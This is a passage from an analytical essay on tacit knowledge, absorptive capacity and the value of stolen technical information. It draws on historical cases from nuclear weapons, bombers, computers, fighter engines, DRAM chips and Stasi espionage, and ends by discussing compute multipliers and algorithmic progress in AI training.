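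The skill therefore reached Glasgow about a year after the first visit, although it had not spread beyond Moscow in the previous twenty years. The visits do not explain the whole difference. Collins attributes only part of the delay to tacit knowledge, and the Cold War had kept the groups apart. An Australian group also reported in July 1999 that it had independently reproduced the Russian results.

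Collins defines tacit knowledge as knowledge or ability that scientists can pass on by personal contact but cannot put, or have not put, into formulas, diagrams or instructions. He divides it into five kinds:

1. Concealed knowledge is what people keep to themselves or what journals have no room for. The Glasgow group pumped air out of the chamber for about two and a half hours before each run. Checkhov took half as long and saved the best vacuum for the final measurement, so he could fit in more trial runs. A published report would probably not mention the vacuum in trial runs.
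2. Mismatched salience arises when the expert and the learner pay attention to different things. The expert does not think to mention something, and the learner does not know to ask. Checkhov used very short threads, which were less likely to vibrate in time with the crystal and drain its energy. A diagram in the Russians' book did show a short thread, but a reader could easily take it for a sketch that was not to scale.
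3. Ostensive knowledge is what someone has to show, because words and pictures will not convey it. The thread needs a film of grease, and the Russians' book even suggests pork fat, but no one has words for exactly how much. With too much grease the crystal wobbles, and with too little the thread sticks and slips.
4. Unrecognized knowledge affects the result without either person knowing that it matters. Checkhov sometimes greased a thread by running it over the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group copied him and discovered by trial and error that only some people's skin produced suitable grease.
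5. Uncognized knowledge is what people use without knowing how, as when they speak grammatically in their native language. Collins thinks that none of this passed between Moscow and Glasgow, because both groups already shared the general language of physics.

The boundaries are loose, and Collins puts greasing under three of the headings. He also thinks the visits taught the Glasgow group how hard the measurement was. Its leader said that they learned patience most of all. They used to accept a value after a morning of consistent results, while Checkhov would keep making tiny adjustments for days. Collins suggests that scientists should publish how hard a measurement was. In his made-up example, a paper would report that the first success took 17 months and about 165 runs, and that a new sample now takes about seven runs.

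### Whether engineers could forget how to make nuclear weapons

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi took this argument furthest in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996). Unlike a document, a tacit skill disappears if nobody practises or teaches it. If designing and building nuclear weapons depends on such skills, and everyone stopped for long enough (they suggest two generations), later engineers would have to reinvent the weapons, even if they had all the old documents.

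Part of the evidence comes from Los Alamos. Its future director, Robert Oppenheimer, thought in 1942 that three experienced physicists and perhaps as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for 43 people. Less than three years later it had a technical staff of about 3,000, many of them working on practical problems that the physicists had underestimated, such as moulding explosives without cracks or bubbles.

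MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former members of weapons laboratories. Designers told them that their computer programs, which had up to a million lines of code, still left out important physics, and that a prediction within 25 per cent of the measured yield was pretty good. The designers used their judgement to compensate for these shortcomings. One had tried to write this judgement down in a classified textbook and found that he could not. A new designer needed about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to be fully trained.

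These designers had a reason to say so, because many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests, and the claim that skills decay without testing is a good argument against one. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge this, but point out that laboratory staff who favoured a ban also accepted that tacit knowledge mattered.

Britain's bomb is better evidence because it does not depend on what designers say about themselves. More than twenty scientists from the British mission had worked at Los Alamos, and after the war some of them wrote a manual from memory, hoping it would let Britain copy the American plutonium bomb. One was Klaus Fuchs. As Dennis points out, Britain had Fuchs in person, while the Soviet Union had only his documents. Yet the British took five years to build a bomb, a year longer than the Soviets. None of them knew how to make crucibles that molten plutonium would not corrode. Their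 explosive charges shrank unevenly in the moulds, and they had to fill the gaps with adhesive tape.

Britain had less money for the work and struggled to get skilled staff released from other projects, so the comparison is unfair. But it still counts against the idea that a few experienced people can bring a whole technology with them. Each member of the British group brought the skills of the job he had done, and none of them had done every job.

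Pakistan seems to have had a bomb design but no one who had built a bomb from it. American officials say China gave it the plans for a bomb that had already worked in a test, and that the Pakistanis still needed several years to master implosion.

Dennis adds the example of Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, whose first two bombs failed in 1953 even though its staff could read everything Los Alamos had written. But Livermore had deliberately chosen an untried nuclear material, which makes the failures weaker evidence than they seem. By contrast, other countries' first tests all seem to have worked, mostly without much help from anyone who had built a bomb before. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that this is awkward for a strong version of their argument. Dennis concludes more modestly, and probably correctly, that a lack of tacit knowledge makes a weapons programme slower and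 more expensive but is unlikely to stop it.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, Livermore began a secret experiment to find out whether physicists with no access to secrets could design a nuclear bomb. The National Security Archive (2025) has collected the surviving papers. The laboratory chose two physicists who had just finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. None of them had experience with weapons. They played an unnamed "Nth country" and had to design a nuclear explosive powerful enough to matter militarily, using only published literature.

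They thought a uranium gun would be much quicker to design, but they picked the plutonium implosion bomb partly because it was a more interesting problem. They finished in December 1966, after about three person-years of work, almost half of which they spent on the final report and other documents. The following April, Livermore gave them the results of an imaginary test. Someone at the laboratory later told Dobson that the bomb would have made "a pretty impressive bang", roughly as big as the Hiroshima explosion.

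Livermore tried hard to keep tacit knowledge out of the Nth Country Experiment. *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969) explains that the physicists could communicate with the committee overseeing them only in writing, in case a raised eyebrow gave something away. The staff who ran experiments and calculations for the physicists answered only what they were asked. James Frank, the weapons designer who introduced the briefings, compared this to a man who is asked whether a road goes to Boston and says yes, without mentioning that the traveller is facing the wrong way.

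This result is consistent with MacKenzie and Spinardi, because the experiment was about designing a bomb, while most of the trouble in Britain and at Los Alamos came from building one. Good physicists can use published theory to do much of the design work, such as choosing materials and dimensions and calculating what will happen. Building the bomb also requires casting the explosives, machining the plutonium and running the reactor that makes it. The organisers deliberately excluded engineering and fabrication and assumed that the country would have the plutonium. The physicists estimated in their papers that a reactor and processing plants would cost $60 million and need several hundred staff.

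That does not settle the whole disagreement, because MacKenzie and Spinardi think design needs tacit knowledge too. But their interviewees mostly worked on compact modern weapons, in which a small miscalculation can ruin the result. The Livermore physicists' design was cruder, which left more room for error. It would fit in an aeroplane or a truck but not on a missile.

They also relied on more than written documents. They had learned how to do research during their doctorates, and skilled staff carried out the experiments they asked for. Frank said that not just any three physicists could have done it, and ranked these three in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. Unlike the scientists of 1943, they knew that a bomb was possible and had twenty more years of literature on explosives and reactors. Nobody built the bomb, so the conclusion that it would have worked is a judgement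 by Livermore's experts.

The most useful number for estimating the value of a theft is the effort it saves. Stealing a basic nuclear weapon design in the 1960s would have saved a good team at most three person-years of work. That is little in a programme that needs a reactor and hundreds of people, unless the rest of the programme is waiting for the design.

Someone later asked Dobson and Selden what they would tell their spies to steal, now that they understood nuclear explosives. The American government has blacked out their answer.

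### Knowledge that people have not bothered to write down

Collins's definition covers knowledge that people cannot write down as well as knowledge that they could write down but have not. In 2000 three economists, Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray, argued in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* that sociologists had badly overused the idea of tacit knowledge. They argued that much of what looks tacit is knowledge that no one has had enough reason to write down. Writing good instructions and keeping them up to date takes time and money. If only a dozen people need them and they all work in the same building, talking takes less of both. The economists also noted that experts may know a manual so well that they never open it, so an outsider can mistake their behaviour for an unwritten skill.

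The history of the TEA laser partly supports them. By 1974 the knowledge of how to build one had become worth writing down, and someone had published an article with unusually full instructions, including scale drawings, part numbers and directions for making one of the tools. But an American university laboratory that set out to follow the article began by phoning its authors to check the tolerances, and changed the electrode material as a result of the call.

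Skills can also be built into machines. Dennis gives the example of the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA. Early on, each laboratory depended on a technician with "golden hands" who could make it work, but now laboratories buy a machine instead.

The weapons designer who gave up on his textbook is harder for the economists to explain. He had the motive to write, the necessary clearance and presumably the time. He said the subject was "too dynamic", which could mean that the knowledge was hard to put into words or just that it changed faster than he could revise the book. Unrecognized knowledge is a clearer exception, because people cannot write down what they do not know they are doing, however much they are paid. Money may still fund the research that reveals it.

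This disagreement affects how much a spy can learn by bugging a laboratory. A recording will not contain a skill that cannot be put into words. But the more often the economists are right that people have merely found a skill too much work to write up, the more the spy can learn, because people probably explain such skills to each other aloud all the time.

### What an eavesdropper would learn

None of these studies tested a team that had only recordings of someone else's meetings. The table below is therefore a judgement, based on the laser and sapphire studies, about how well each of Collins's five kinds of knowledge would transfer through such recordings.

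| Kind of knowledge | Published paper | Overheard talk | Two-way contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Mostly missing | Mostly there, if it comes up | Depends on how open the expert is |
| Mismatched salience | Usually missing | There when someone explains it to a newcomer or something breaks | Comes out as the learner tries, fails and asks |
| Ostensive | Missing | Missing from sound, partly there in video, slides and screenshots | There |
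| Unrecognized | Missing | Missing until the speakers discover it themselves | The learner may copy it without noticing |
| Uncognized | Missing | Missing, though a trained rival already has most of it | Passes slowly, through apprenticeship |

An eavesdropper may pick up more concealed knowledge than an invited guest. The scientists Collins interviewed were guarded with visitors from competing laboratories, but had much less reason to be with their own colleagues. People in a meeting mention settings, failed attempts and doubts about their own results, most of which a paper leaves out.

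Recordings can also reveal how hard something is and whether it works. One physicist told Collins that getting a helium-neon laser going took so much patience that nobody would believe it could work without already knowing that it did. "Once you know it will go you can do it," he said. That knowledge is easy to steal and takes no skill to understand.

An eavesdropper also hears the questions experts ask each other. Dobson and colleagues thought that coming up with the right questions was a large part of designing a bomb. A recording of what researchers at an AI laboratory worry about could help a rival even if it ends before they find the answers.

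Mismatched salience is less predictable. Longtime colleagues leave out what they all know, so their conversation can be harder to follow than a paper written for strangers. A new employee's first weeks might be more useful to a spy than a meeting of senior staff, because someone has to explain things to the newcomer. An eavesdropper also picks up the speakers' mistakes. A spy who overheard the mistaken claim that a laser's electrodes needed very precise machining would have believed it, and would not have heard about the banister rail, because that was in another laboratory.

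An audio recording loses most ostensive knowledge, which people pass on by pointing or showing. If an engineer looks at a graph of a training run and says it "looks wrong", the recording captures the remark but not the graph. But much of what AI researchers handle is already text and numbers, which they can paste into a message. Their work may require less showing by hand than greasing a thread does, so stolen messages and slides could well be worth more than a recording of the same meeting.

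An eavesdropper who tries something and fails can never go back to ask why. Nearly all the successful transfers that Collins describes depended on being able to do this. The Glasgow group lost three weeks to a crystal that was worse than Checkhov had said, and solved the problem by emailing him. He found the mistake only because they asked, so a microphone in Moscow might never have picked it up. A thief with a copy of the Moscow notebooks could have found the right figure, but only by thinking to check a statement that the Glasgow group had taken on trust.

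## What a thief must already have: aircraft, computers, chips and East German industry

The physicists in Glasgow could learn the Moscow group's measurement because they already had a laboratory and knew how to measure vibrations. The same instruction would have been of little use to botanists. Economists call this *absorptive capacity*, meaning the skills, equipment and prior research that let an organisation use outside knowledge.

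*Absorptive Capacity* (1990), by Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, defines the term as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it to commercial ends. Cohen and Levinthal argue that this ability comes mostly from what the firm already knows about related subjects, much of which it learns by doing its own research. Research therefore helps a firm use other people's discoveries as well as make its own. A firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field can fall so far behind that it no longer notices which outside ideas matter.

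A thief can fail at any of these stages. Soviet physicists had Fuchs's account of radiation implosion for six years without recognising its value. Other thieves understand a stolen design but have no factory that can make it.

### A bomber copied part by part

In the second half of 1944, three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union was not yet at war with Japan, so it interned the crews and kept the aircraft. The B-29 was the most advanced bomber in the world, and the United States had refused to supply the Soviets with any.

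In June 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29. Tupolev's engineers took one aircraft apart, flew another and kept the third for reference. They measured and drew about 105,000 parts. Their copy, the Tu-4, first flew on 19 May 1947, four years and eight months after the B-29's first flight. It entered service in 1949, five years after the B-29.

The Soviet engineers who copied the B-29 had three complete aircraft, far more than any eavesdropper could get, but they still had to work out how thick to make each part. American aluminium sheet came in fractions of an inch, and Soviet mills rolled it in millimetres. Rounding every sheet up would have made the bomber too heavy, and rounding down would have made it too weak, so the engineers recalculated the strength of the structure and chose a thickness for each part. They could do this because they had been designing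 large aircraft for two decades, and their copy, the Tu-4, was only about one per cent heavier than the B-29. Its engine was a Soviet bureau's own design, though closely related to the Wright engine in the B-29. The bureau had started out in the 1930s by building American Wright engines under licence.

Even so, the Tu-4 took about as long as the B-29 to go from order to first flight. It flew 23 months after Stalin's order, while the first B-29 prototype flew about two years after the US Army ordered it in the late summer of 1940. The comparison is a little unfair to Tupolev, because his first Tu-4s were production aircraft and Soviet industry started from further behind. But copying probably helped him more by avoiding the risk of a bad design than by saving time.

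### A computer that anyone could read about

IBM announced the System/360 in April 1964 and delivered the first machines in 1965. It was a family of large and small computers that could all run the same programs because they used the same basic instructions. IBM published these instructions in a manual to let customers write programs, so anyone could learn the central idea without spying.

How quickly readers could use the manual depended on what else they had. The American company RCA announced a family of computers with largely the same instructions as the System/360 in December 1964 and was delivering the main models by about 1966. The Soviet government decided to copy the System/360 at the end of 1967, and its Eastern European allies later joined the project. The first Soviet machine, the ES-1020, followed in about 1972, seven years after IBM's first deliveries and more than four years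 after the decision. RCA could buy good transistors and disk drives from American suppliers. A Western trade embargo limited what the Soviet bloc could buy, so it had to develop most of these parts itself.

Spies also helped East Germany build computers. By 1970, East German experts had acquired and taken apart more than a dozen Western computers, including a System/360, according to *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2017), which draws on the work of the historian Kristie Macrakis. Macrakis also found that by 1973 the state company Robotron was making 80 to 100 computers a year.

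The main benefit of compatibility with IBM was access to software. An Eastern machine that could execute IBM's instructions could run IBM's operating systems and many Western programs with some adaptation. This software was already finished, and copying it took only as long as copying a tape.

IBM announced the System/370 in 1970, before the first Soviet copy of its predecessor was in production. Soviet versions of the System/370 arrived in the late 1970s, so after a decade of copying the lag was about seven years. Several Soviet computer scientists later complained that the decision to copy IBM had taken money and people away from their own designs. They may have been right, although those designs would have had to use the same poor components.

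### Jet engines and the limits of theft

A modern jet fighter is much harder to copy than a 1940s bomber. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this has sharply reduced what espionage can achieve. Copying makes sense only if it is quicker and cheaper than inventing. They say this requires that the copier can acquire the necessary industry and skills fairly easily, and that the originator's know-how spreads easily.

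They think both conditions held for battleships before the First World War. Britain's *Dreadnought* entered service in December 1906, and Germany had its first equivalent, the *Nassau*, less than three years later. By contrast, they say China has struggled to imitate the American F-22 stealth fighter, despite globalisation and extensive cyber espionage.

They attribute the difference to complexity. They report that a combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s. Such counts depend heavily on what is called a component, since Tupolev's engineers already found about 105,000 parts in a B-29. The growth of software is better evidence of rising complexity. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had 1,000 lines of code, the F-22 has 1.7 million and the newer F-35 has 5.6 million. In War on the Rocks' *Is China Ahead of America in Next-Generation Unmanned Aircraft?*, the Gillis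 give 5.9 defects per 1,000 lines as an example of a relatively small error rate. At that rate, the F-35's code would contain about 33,000 defects, and a few of them could ground the aircraft. Someone who stole the code would also get the defects and would lack the engineers who knew about them.

Engines are the best example of what a copier cannot learn by examining a finished product. In a turbofan, the usual engine of a modern fighter, turbine blades spin in gas hotter than the melting point of their own metal. They survive because of tiny cooling channels, heat-resistant coatings and a casting process that grows each blade as a single crystal. An engineer with a foreign engine can measure a blade and analyse its alloy, but cannot work out the furnace temperatures and timings that produced it. A deviation of a tenth of a millimetre in the gap around a rotating part can affect the whole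 engine. Gilli and Gilli point out in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019) that even a 0.1 per cent chance of engine failure is unacceptable for a single-engine fighter.

China had foreign engines to study for many years because it bought Russian fighters and assembled some under licence. Yet in 2011 its two best fighters in production, the J-10 and the J-11B, still used imported Russian turbofans, according to *Buy, Build, or Steal*, a study from the US National Defense University. China had developed the J-10 with Israeli help and reverse-engineered the J-11B from the Russian Su-27.

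China's lag behind the United States in whole fighter aircraft has shrunk. The J-10 became operational in 2006, 27 years after the comparable American F-16. China's first stealth fighter, the J-20, became operational in 2017, only 12 years after the F-22 (Cliff, *China's Development of Advanced Fighter Technology*, 2021). If growing complexity made copying steadily harder, the lag should have grown. Espionage may have helped shorten it. In 2016 a Chinese businessman, Su Bin, pleaded guilty in the United States to conspiring to steal data on several military aircraft, including the F-22 and the F-35. But nobody outside China knows how much of this data the J-20's designers used.

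The Gillis could fairly answer that the J-20 of 2017 was not the equal of the F-22. It flew with Russian engines, and then with a Chinese stopgap that could not keep it supersonic without burning extra fuel in an afterburner. It is only now entering service with the WS-15, the engine China intended for it, according to 19FortyFive's *The J-20 Stealth Fighter Spent Years Flying On Borrowed Engines* (2026). The WS-15 is more powerful on paper than the F-22's engine, but its reliability is unproven. Counting to 2026, the lag is about 21 years, which is still shorter than 27 years. But the engine delay suggests that a copier can match an aircraft's shape much sooner than its engine.

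Michael Horowitz, a political scientist whom the Gillis criticise, had written that specific military technologies are not difficult to copy. He had also warned that they could become more "lootable" as armed forces rely on commercial technology. He and Shahryar Pasandideh replied in the same journal, and the Gillis answered them (Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues, *Correspondence*, 2019). Horowitz's earlier point about commercial technology seems more relevant to AI, because anyone not excluded by export controls can buy the chips and much of the software.

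The battleship and stealth fighter cases also differ in how capable the copying country was. Germany in 1906 was one of the world's leading industrial powers, with a large steel industry and experienced shipyards, while China in the 1990s was far behind the United States in aviation. Germany might have copied faster because of its greater absorptive capacity, even if the two weapons had been equally complex.

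*Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, testimony given to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission in 2014, supports this reading. It attributes China's better weapons to a combination of improved manufacturing at home and foreign technology, some of it stolen. If so, a theft can be worth little when it happens and much more ten years later, when the thief's factories have improved, provided the technology is still useful.

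### Samsung's 620 steps

Computer chips are at least as hard to make as jet engines, and in one recent case the same company got both the instructions and the people who understood them. ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is a Chinese maker of DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. Samsung had spent 1.6 trillion won, more than a billion dollars, on a process for making 18-nanometre DRAM. The process leaked to CXMT in 2016, the year CXMT was set up, according to a report in the South Korean newspaper Segye Ilbo (Yoo 2026, *‘수십조원 피해’ 메모리 기술 유출*). CXMT then mass-produced DRAM.

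TechSpot's *Chinese memory firm CXMT relied on leaked Samsung technology* (2026) reports the testimony in a South Korean court of a former Samsung engineer surnamed Jeon, who moved to CXMT after almost three decades at Samsung. He said leaked technology had let CXMT skip years of research. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaker CXMT allegedly used a written roadmap to steal Samsung DRAM* reports that a South Korean court found in September 2026 that a 620-step recipe had been taken in a scheme called "Project Hefei", after CXMT's home city.

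That month a former Samsung manager, who had received a heavy sentence from a lower court, also admitted wrongdoing for the first time. He told the appeal court that the process CXMT used was Samsung's, according to Chae (2026), in *100% 삼성 것* ("100 per cent Samsung's"). His admission is weaker evidence because a defendant who is appealing may gain from showing remorse, but Jeon's testimony supports it.

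A chip factory lays down thin films on a disc of silicon, prints patterns on them with light, etches parts away and cleans the surface, and repeats these steps many times. Each step has settings such as temperature, pressure, gas flow and time. A company without a recipe has to find an order of steps and a set of settings that work, and each trial can take weeks or months to pass through the factory. With a stolen recipe, CXMT could skip much of that search.

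It does not make the steps succeed. Suppose that each of 620 steps leaves 99.9 per cent of the chips undamaged, and that failures at different steps are independent. Then 0.999^620, or about 54 per cent, of the chips survive. If each step is only 99 per cent reliable, 0.99^620, or about 0.2 per cent, survive, and the factory is worthless. The same settings also give slightly different results on different machines. Someone therefore has to find the steps that are ruining chips and adjust them, and an engineer who has done this for years at Samsung knows which steps to check first.

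One would expect this division of labour from the technology, but the court case cannot confirm it, because the documents and the engineers reached CXMT together and no one ran the factory with only one of them. CXMT has said that it also built on a large archive of technical files legally acquired from Qimonda, a German memory maker that went bankrupt in 2009. Those files described an older generation of chips. If they had been enough, CXMT would have had much less reason to recruit engineers from Samsung, although companies also hire experienced people simply because they are good.

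Fujian Jinhua, another Chinese memory maker, had the documents and the people but lost the machines. Its Taiwanese partner, UMC, hired engineers from the American company Micron, and some of them brought confidential files. In October 2018 the US government barred American firms from supplying Jinhua without a licence. Equipment makers withdrew their staff, and Jinhua's plans for mass production stalled. UMC pleaded guilty in 2020 to receiving a trade secret and paid a $60 million fine. An American judge acquitted Jinhua itself in 2024, so the case does not establish that Jinhua stole anything, but it still shows the effect of losing the equipment.

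Samsung began mass-producing its 18-nanometre DRAM in February 2016, and CXMT announced production on a 19-nanometre process in September 2019, about three and a half years later. The table compares this lag with the others.

| Copy | What the copier had from outside | What it could already do | Lag behind the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tu-4 bomber | Three complete aircraft | Design and build heavy bombers and their engines | 4 years 8 months (first flight) |
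| Soviet System/360 | Public manuals, software and some machines | Build computers, but with poor components | About 7 years |
| J-20 airframe | Possibly stolen design data | Build ordinary modern fighters | 12 years |
| J-20 with its intended engine | Russian engines to study | Build engines, but not reliable advanced ones | About 21 years |
| CXMT's first DRAM | Samsung's process, its engineers and Qimonda's files | Little of its own, but it could buy machines | About 3.5 years |

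These lags remained after the copying, so they do not measure how much time copying saved. They also depend on when the copier started. Still, CXMT had the shortest lag despite having the least experience as a company, which suggests that a thief can buy absorptive capacity by hiring people who already have it and ordering the same machines. The Soviet computer industry could not do this.

### Twenty years of East German espionage

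Single cases cannot show how often stolen information is useful, because historians mostly write about thefts that produced something. East Germany offers a rare chance to study successful and useless thefts together. Its secret police, the Stasi, ran a large programme of industrial espionage in the West, and the foreign intelligence branch kept an electronic record of what its informants sent, which survived the fall of the Berlin Wall by luck. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses that record to estimate how much stolen information helped East German industry.

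Their 2017 working paper describes the data and method in detail. The database lists 189,725 pieces of scientific and technical information that arrived between 1968 and 1989. Each entry gives the date of arrival, the source's code name and registration number, and an average of about six keywords. Half of the 2,968 informants sent four items or fewer. The most productive, code-named Froebel, worked at the East German embassy in Washington and sent 5,344.

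Glitz and Meyersson matched as many of the 2,000 most common keywords as they could, such as "Optics" and "Metallurgy", to 16 industries. An item counted towards every industry its keywords matched. They assigned 151,627 items to at least one industry, and about two-thirds of these concerned computers, electronics and office machines.

They then needed to know how far each East German industry was behind its West German counterpart. They used total factor productivity (TFP), which measures how much an industry produces from a given amount of labour and capital. They calculated its growth as

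growth in TFP = growth in output per worker − 0.33 × growth in capital per worker

where 0.33 is a standard assumption about capital's share of output. The level of West German productivity divided by the East German level is the productivity gap. For each industry, they compared the items received over three years, per million euros of output, with the change in the gap over the following three years. Their calculation removed differences that were constant within an industry or common to all industries in a given year. It also allowed for the size of the gap at the start and for each country's patent applications, which stood in for ordinary research.

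A gap that narrowed after more spying may have narrowed for other reasons. The Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that the government already expected to catch up. Or West German industries that were advancing fast might have had more to steal, which would make spying look less useful than it was. Glitz and Meyersson tried to correct for these problems in two ways. First, they used only informants who were already active in 1970 and assumed that each industry's share of their reports stayed fixed, so that later changes in the government's priorities could not affect the shares. Second, they looked at informants who had stopped reporting, often perhaps because they retired or changed jobs. If an industry's progress slowed after a good source left for one of these reasons, the loss of information was probably the cause.

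Both methods gave somewhat larger effects than the simple comparison, though the differences could have been due to chance. The paper also compared West Germany with 18 other developed countries that did not receive the Stasi's information. If the result had come from something unusual about West German growth, the gap with those countries should have narrowed too, and it did not. The effect also came almost entirely from faster growth in the East rather than slower growth in the West. This is not proof, since there are only 16 industries and half of the comparison relies on East German statistics, but it is about as good as one could hope for when studying secret activity.

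Without espionage, the ratio of East to West German productivity would have been 13.3 per cent lower at the end of the Cold War, according to the final version of the study. The working paper's estimate was about 6 per cent. Both versions use the same basic data, so the difference shows how sensitive such estimates are to the details of the method. In both versions, espionage narrowed the productivity gap but left most of it in place. In the working paper, West German productivity was still almost three times the East German level in 1989.

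### Few useful items, and few industries that could use them

From 1980, Stasi evaluators graded many incoming items from one to five, and rated only 2.8 per cent of them "very valuable". In the working paper, a very valuable item had about 80 times the estimated effect of an average item. The large middle group of items had no clear effect, so much of what the spies sent was probably useless.

However, items that evaluators graded as low value also seemed to help, while items one grade below the top did not, so the exact multiple should not be taken too seriously. But the published version also concludes that a few high-quality items accounted for most of the benefit. A spy with a year of recorded meetings might well find that a few parts hold most of the value, and would need people who could pick them out.

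Espionage also helped most where East Germany's productivity was closest to the West's. Glitz and Meyersson divided their observations into four groups by the initial productivity gap. The effect per item in the group with the smallest gap was three times that in the next group and about twelve times that in the group with the largest gap, where they could not distinguish it from zero. They suggest that engineers in the more advanced industries were better able to use what they received, an ability Cohen and Levinthal call absorptive capacity.

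Diminishing returns could also explain some of this. Electronics was among the industries furthest behind, but it also received far more items than any other. East German engineers presumably learned less from the hundred-thousandth document about electronics than from the hundredth about something else. If so, the effect per item would be small in electronics even if its engineers were excellent.

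Electronics still seems to have gained a good deal from espionage in total. The working paper estimates that West German productivity in the industry was 5.2 times the East German level in 1989, and would have been 6.6 times without espionage. The ratio had been 4.8 in 1972, so espionage slowed East Germany's decline relative to the West but did not stop it.

A decline in East Germany's own research offset part of the gain. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Macrakis judges the whole programme a failure, arguing that secrecy was incompatible with scientific work and that theft drew resources away from invention. Glitz and Meyersson consider it a success even after allowing for the lost patents. The two views are easier to reconcile over a longer period, because Cohen and Levinthal's argument implies that a country that does less research of its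 own will gradually become worse at using what it steals. A study that ends in 1989 might miss much of that harm.

Glitz and Meyersson also estimate the benefit in 1988 at about 4.6 billion euros, while the foreign intelligence branch's annual operating budget was tens of millions of marks. Comparing the two figures overstates the return on spying, because the budget excludes the cost of the engineers and factories that turned stolen documents into products.

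### From productivity to months

The productivity gain can be converted roughly into years of growth. East German productivity grew by about 1.5 per cent a year over the period. If the East-to-West productivity ratio would have been 13.3 per cent lower without espionage, then espionage raised East German productivity by about 15 per cent, which is roughly nine years of growth at that rate. The working paper's smaller effect is equivalent to four years.

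Neither answer means much. West Germany was almost three times as productive as East Germany, and its productivity grew by only about 0.8 per cent a year, so the same arithmetic would put it about 127 years ahead, which is plainly wrong. Productivity depends on management, shortages of materials and the age of machines as well as on technology, and East Germany had trouble with all of these. Engineers can therefore know exactly how a rival makes something and still need twice as many workers to make it.

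The opposite error is also possible, because a theft may save years on a prototype without measurably raising productivity. In November 1986 the head of the optics company Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. Informants delivered samples and manufacturing technology between May and September 1988. That September the company presented its first one-megabit chips to the country's leader, Erich Honecker, about two years after Toshiba had begun mass production. The lag was short when measured by the first working chip, but East Germany never managed to mass-produce its own.

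The productivity figures give a rough estimate of how much of the gap espionage closed. On a logarithmic scale, which treats equal percentage differences as equal steps, the working paper's estimates come to about 5 per cent for industry as a whole and 13 per cent for electronics. The published study's larger effect would raise the figure for industry as a whole to about 12 per cent, if the size of the gap is unchanged. These shares are smaller than the 20 to 33 per cent of the American lead that was probably lost to atomic espionage, but they measure productivity, not time. They also average over whole industries, including many products that no one spied on.

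The victim's losses are also a poor measure of what the thief gained. *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) examines 164 publicly known incidents, mostly involving American firms and China. Five years after a successful theft, the victims' revenue and research spending were about 40 per cent lower than they would otherwise have been. Failed attempts had no such effect, which suggests that the thefts caused the losses. American exports in the affected industries fell by a similar amount over ten years, but the study found no evidence that Chinese exporters gained market share as a result. Such a gain would have been hard to detect, because Chinese exports were growing even in industries where the theft had failed.

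The victims' losses were concentrated in industries that spend relatively little on research. Kao and Tadepalli think this is because the important technologies in those industries are well established and the victims are not replacing them. In an industry that changes every few months, much of what a thief takes will be out of date before the thief has learned to use it.

Some stolen information takes hardly any absorptive capacity to use. Kao and Tadepalli describe the case of Orbit Irrigation, an American sprinkler maker. The head of operations at its plant in China passed the company's pricing strategy to a Chinese competitor, which used it to undercut Orbit. The competitor already made irrigation equipment and only had to lower its prices.

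## How a small AI research idea becomes a large saving in computing power

A company that already trains large AI models is in a similar position to Orbit's competitor when it learns a better training method. It still has to train its next model, but it was going to do that anyway, and now the same chips will produce a better one. Researchers describe the benefit with a formula:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

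Physical compute is the number of calculations that chips carry out in training, usually counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications). Algorithmic efficiency is how much a method achieves with each operation compared with an older method. *Effective compute* is the amount of physical compute the older method would have needed for the same result.

An idea's *compute multiplier* is the factor by which it raises efficiency. Suppose a lab plans a $1 billion training run and finds an idea with a multiplier of 1.5. It can now get the same model for $1 billion ÷ 1.5, or about $667 million. Or it can spend the full $1 billion and get a model that would otherwise have cost $1.5 billion. A rival that steals the idea and plans a run of the same size also saves about $333 million, even if the idea takes a minute to explain. A rival planning a $10 million run saves about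 $3.3 million.

### How fast algorithms improve

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, made the best-known estimate of how quickly such ideas add up. They collected results from hundreds of language models published since 2012 and fitted a formula that relates a model's prediction errors to its size, its amount of training text and its date. They counted any improvement not explained by size or amount of text as algorithmic progress. They found that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of about 2.8-fold per year (2^(12/8)).

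A figure calculated from what is left over depends heavily on assumptions. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* warns that relaxing some of them could change some estimates by close to tenfold. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.)

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) used test scores instead of prediction errors. It put many benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, on a single scale to compare models that had never taken the same test, and estimated a gain of about sixfold per year. Test scores also reflect improvements in post-training, which may be one reason the figure is higher.

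Experiments have found smaller gains. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small models with and without particular techniques and extrapolated the results to the size of 2023 training runs. They could account for a 2.1-fold gain per year. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, retrained small models using the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025 and found a 1.57-fold gain per year.

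| Estimate | Method | Gain per year | Cost a year later of a result that costs $1 billion now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Benchmark scores on one scale | About 6× | $167 million |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Statistical fit to published models | 2.8× | $353 million |
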